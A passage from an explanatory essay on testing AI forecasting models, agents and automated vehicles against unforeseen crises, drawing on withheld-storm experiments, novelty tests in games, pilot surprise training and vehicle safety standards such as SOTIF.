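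The team inferred translocation but did not test it by retraining GraphCast without those distant storms, which would have cost too much. They also found that GraphCast, though trained on similar storms with up to 126 millimeters of rain, predicted only 30 to 60 millimeters five days ahead for five later storms that brought 90 to 100. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this underestimate to such networks smoothing out small-scale detail. But if GraphCast usually underestimates heavy rain that badly, its accuracy in Dubai may have been partly luck rather than translocation.

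### Better forecasts of records

Newer AI models produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one, and they do better on extremes. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on temperature and wind records set in 2022. For heat and cold, the AI models beat a leading physics-based system at almost every forecast length, even for temperatures far beyond the old records. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), the best AI model placed 2025's tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics-based system in about 90% of cases, but still underestimated their peak winds.

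Van Velthoven and colleagues also warn about tests that include only events that turned out to be extreme. A model that produces a single forecast usually learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If 38°C and 44°C are equally likely, it predicts 41°C. In a test that includes only the days that reached 44°C, that forecast is three degrees too low, even though it was the correct average.

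That objection applies to part of FourCastNet's error, since all 20 test storms reached Category 5. It cannot explain why the version trained without strong storms did so much worse than the others, because all the versions were tested on the same storms. The newer studies did not withhold any events from training, so their models may have learned from similar events elsewhere. These studies are good evidence that AI models can forecast record-breaking local events, but they don't show whether the models can forecast events unlike any in their training data.

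### Checking a collection against real storms

Engineers can test the scenarios themselves in a similar way, by checking whether a collection contains a close match for each of a set of real crises. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* reports such a test of StormGen, a diffusion model trained on 268 storms in southeast Texas. A catalog of 6,000 generated storms contained a close match for about 45% of the most severe 2% of real storms. An equally large catalog of observed storms matched 33%, though the difference could be due to chance. A catalog made by moving recorded storms to new places matched 3%. Even the best catalog therefore had no close match for more than half of the most severe storms, but these percentages depend on how similar two storms must be to count as a match.

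In a harder test, the developers removed the 96 stretches of rainfall with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and retrained StormGen. They gave it the first rainfall from each removed stretch and requested an extreme storm. In a typical case, 34% of the generated storms came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity, and this share did not consistently fall for more severe storms.

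This result is compatible with FourCastNet's failure, because FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme, whereas StormGen's users specified that they wanted an extreme storm.

### Surprises from another team

Developers who choose which crisis to withhold know what is coming and may prepare for it without meaning to. In 2019 the American defense research agency DARPA started SAIL-ON, a program that avoided this by dividing the work. Some teams invented changes to games and other test environments, and others built AI agents that had to notice the changes and adapt. The agents' builders did not know what the changes would be.

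Tests of how well agents handle unexpected changes have had mixed results. In 2023, a group from Tufts University and Arizona State University described an agent that played Monopoly while outside evaluators altered the rules or the moves available to it. The agent detected most of the changes and adapted to them well. The same year, researchers at the Australian National University tested agents on novelties in a physics game modeled on *Angry Birds*. People did far better than the agents. Some agents that were good at the normal game did much worse when something changed, and those that could adapt usually took longer than people did.

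Hiding the changes from the agents' builders makes this a better test of unforeseen events than most. But an agent can play many rounds of a game while it adapts, whereas a driverless car may have only one chance. The teams that invented the changes were also limited to what they could think of and program into the game.

### Practiced emergencies in an unpracticed form

Airline pilots train for emergencies in simulators, so researchers can test how well that training carries over to surprises. In 2013 Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that their regular training covered: a stall, wind shear near the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. Each pilot faced them in the usual training format and in a less predictable one. The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way in the usual format, but their responses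 were less appropriate and varied a great deal from pilot to pilot when the emergencies came unexpectedly.

The pilots knew what to do in each emergency, but their training had given them little practice in recognizing one. A test in the familiar format would have missed this weakness. Engineers could easily miss a similar weakness in an AI system if they test it on the scenario templates it trained on.

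In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues in the Netherlands tested a remedy with twenty pilots. Ten practiced responding to control problems in varied, unpredictable scenarios, and the other ten practiced the same failures in a fixed, predictable way. The varied group took longer to identify failures during training. In a later surprise test that required the pilots to apply what they had learned in a new situation, the varied group understood the problem better and performed better. The groups did not differ significantly in control tests that lacked this requirement.

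With ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. If three of ten pilots pass a test in one group, for example, at least nine of ten have to pass in the other for the difference to be statistically significant. Still, OpenAI's robot hand showed a similar pattern with domain randomization. After more varied training, it did slightly worse in simulation but much better in reality. In both studies of pilots, the surprise was an unfamiliar version of a problem they had trained for, so the results are weaker evidence about completely new kinds of emergency.

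### What counts as foreseeable

Song and colleagues note that European approval rules for automated vehicles require manufacturers to test critical scenarios from real driving data and also "reasonably foreseeable" ones. Testing therefore has to go beyond the historical record, and a manufacturer cannot leave out a simultaneous flood and blackout just because none of its cars has been driven in one.

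The standard excludes black swans by definition, but it doesn't specify whose foresight counts. Waymo's backlog of requests might have surprised an engineer who thought only about single traffic signals, but large blackouts had happened before, and people who plan call centers know that a surge in demand creates a queue. Asking specialists from other fields would therefore make more crises foreseeable without requiring anyone to imagine something completely new.

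SOTIF, an international safety standard for vehicles, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, according to the review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). Manufacturers have to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios and judge whether the chance of meeting one is "sufficiently small". The standard suggests 16 methods for assessing the remaining risk. A Good–Turing estimate could help manufacturers judge the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario, but someone still has to decide what chance is acceptable.

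*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) warns that if the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown ones before release may cost too much. It recommends releasing a car once the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety, then monitoring it closely and acting on near misses. Near misses are more common than crashes, so counting them would also make the Good–Turing estimate more precise.

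### How well a known crisis can stand in for an unknown one

Withholding a crisis from training makes it new to the system, but researchers can withhold only crises they already know about. Sun and colleagues could remove strong cyclones because meteorologists knew how to recognize and measure them. FourCastNet's inputs also included the winds and pressures that define a cyclone. An unknown crisis might depend on something no instrument records, and withholding a known crisis cannot test for that.

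Failures in these tests are therefore more informative than successes. If a system cannot cope with a stronger version of a familiar storm, trusting it with something stranger would be unwise. A success may only mean that the remaining data contained something similar, as it probably did in Dubai. Researchers can make the test harder by withholding a mechanism instead of a range of values, as Cha and colleagues did with the springs they added to their walking robot's joints.

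Withholding many kinds of crisis instead of one also helps. The types that appear only once are a good place to start under the Good–Turing argument, because each of those incidents would have been new if it had happened last. Suppose the company with 2,000 incidents trains its system without the 60 types seen once, and the system then fails on 12 of them. An estimated 12 / 2,000, or 0.6%, of future incidents would be of an unseen type and end in failure. This estimate covers only risks that resemble the company's past surprises, and the company needs enough information about each incident to recreate it in a simulator.

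Withholding past events is harder when a language model has trained on much of the public internet. Its training data probably includes accounts of almost any past disaster testers could name, and removing every mention would mean searching all of that data and retraining the model from scratch. Testers can instead use events that happened after the training data ended, which the model's developers could not have known about at the time.
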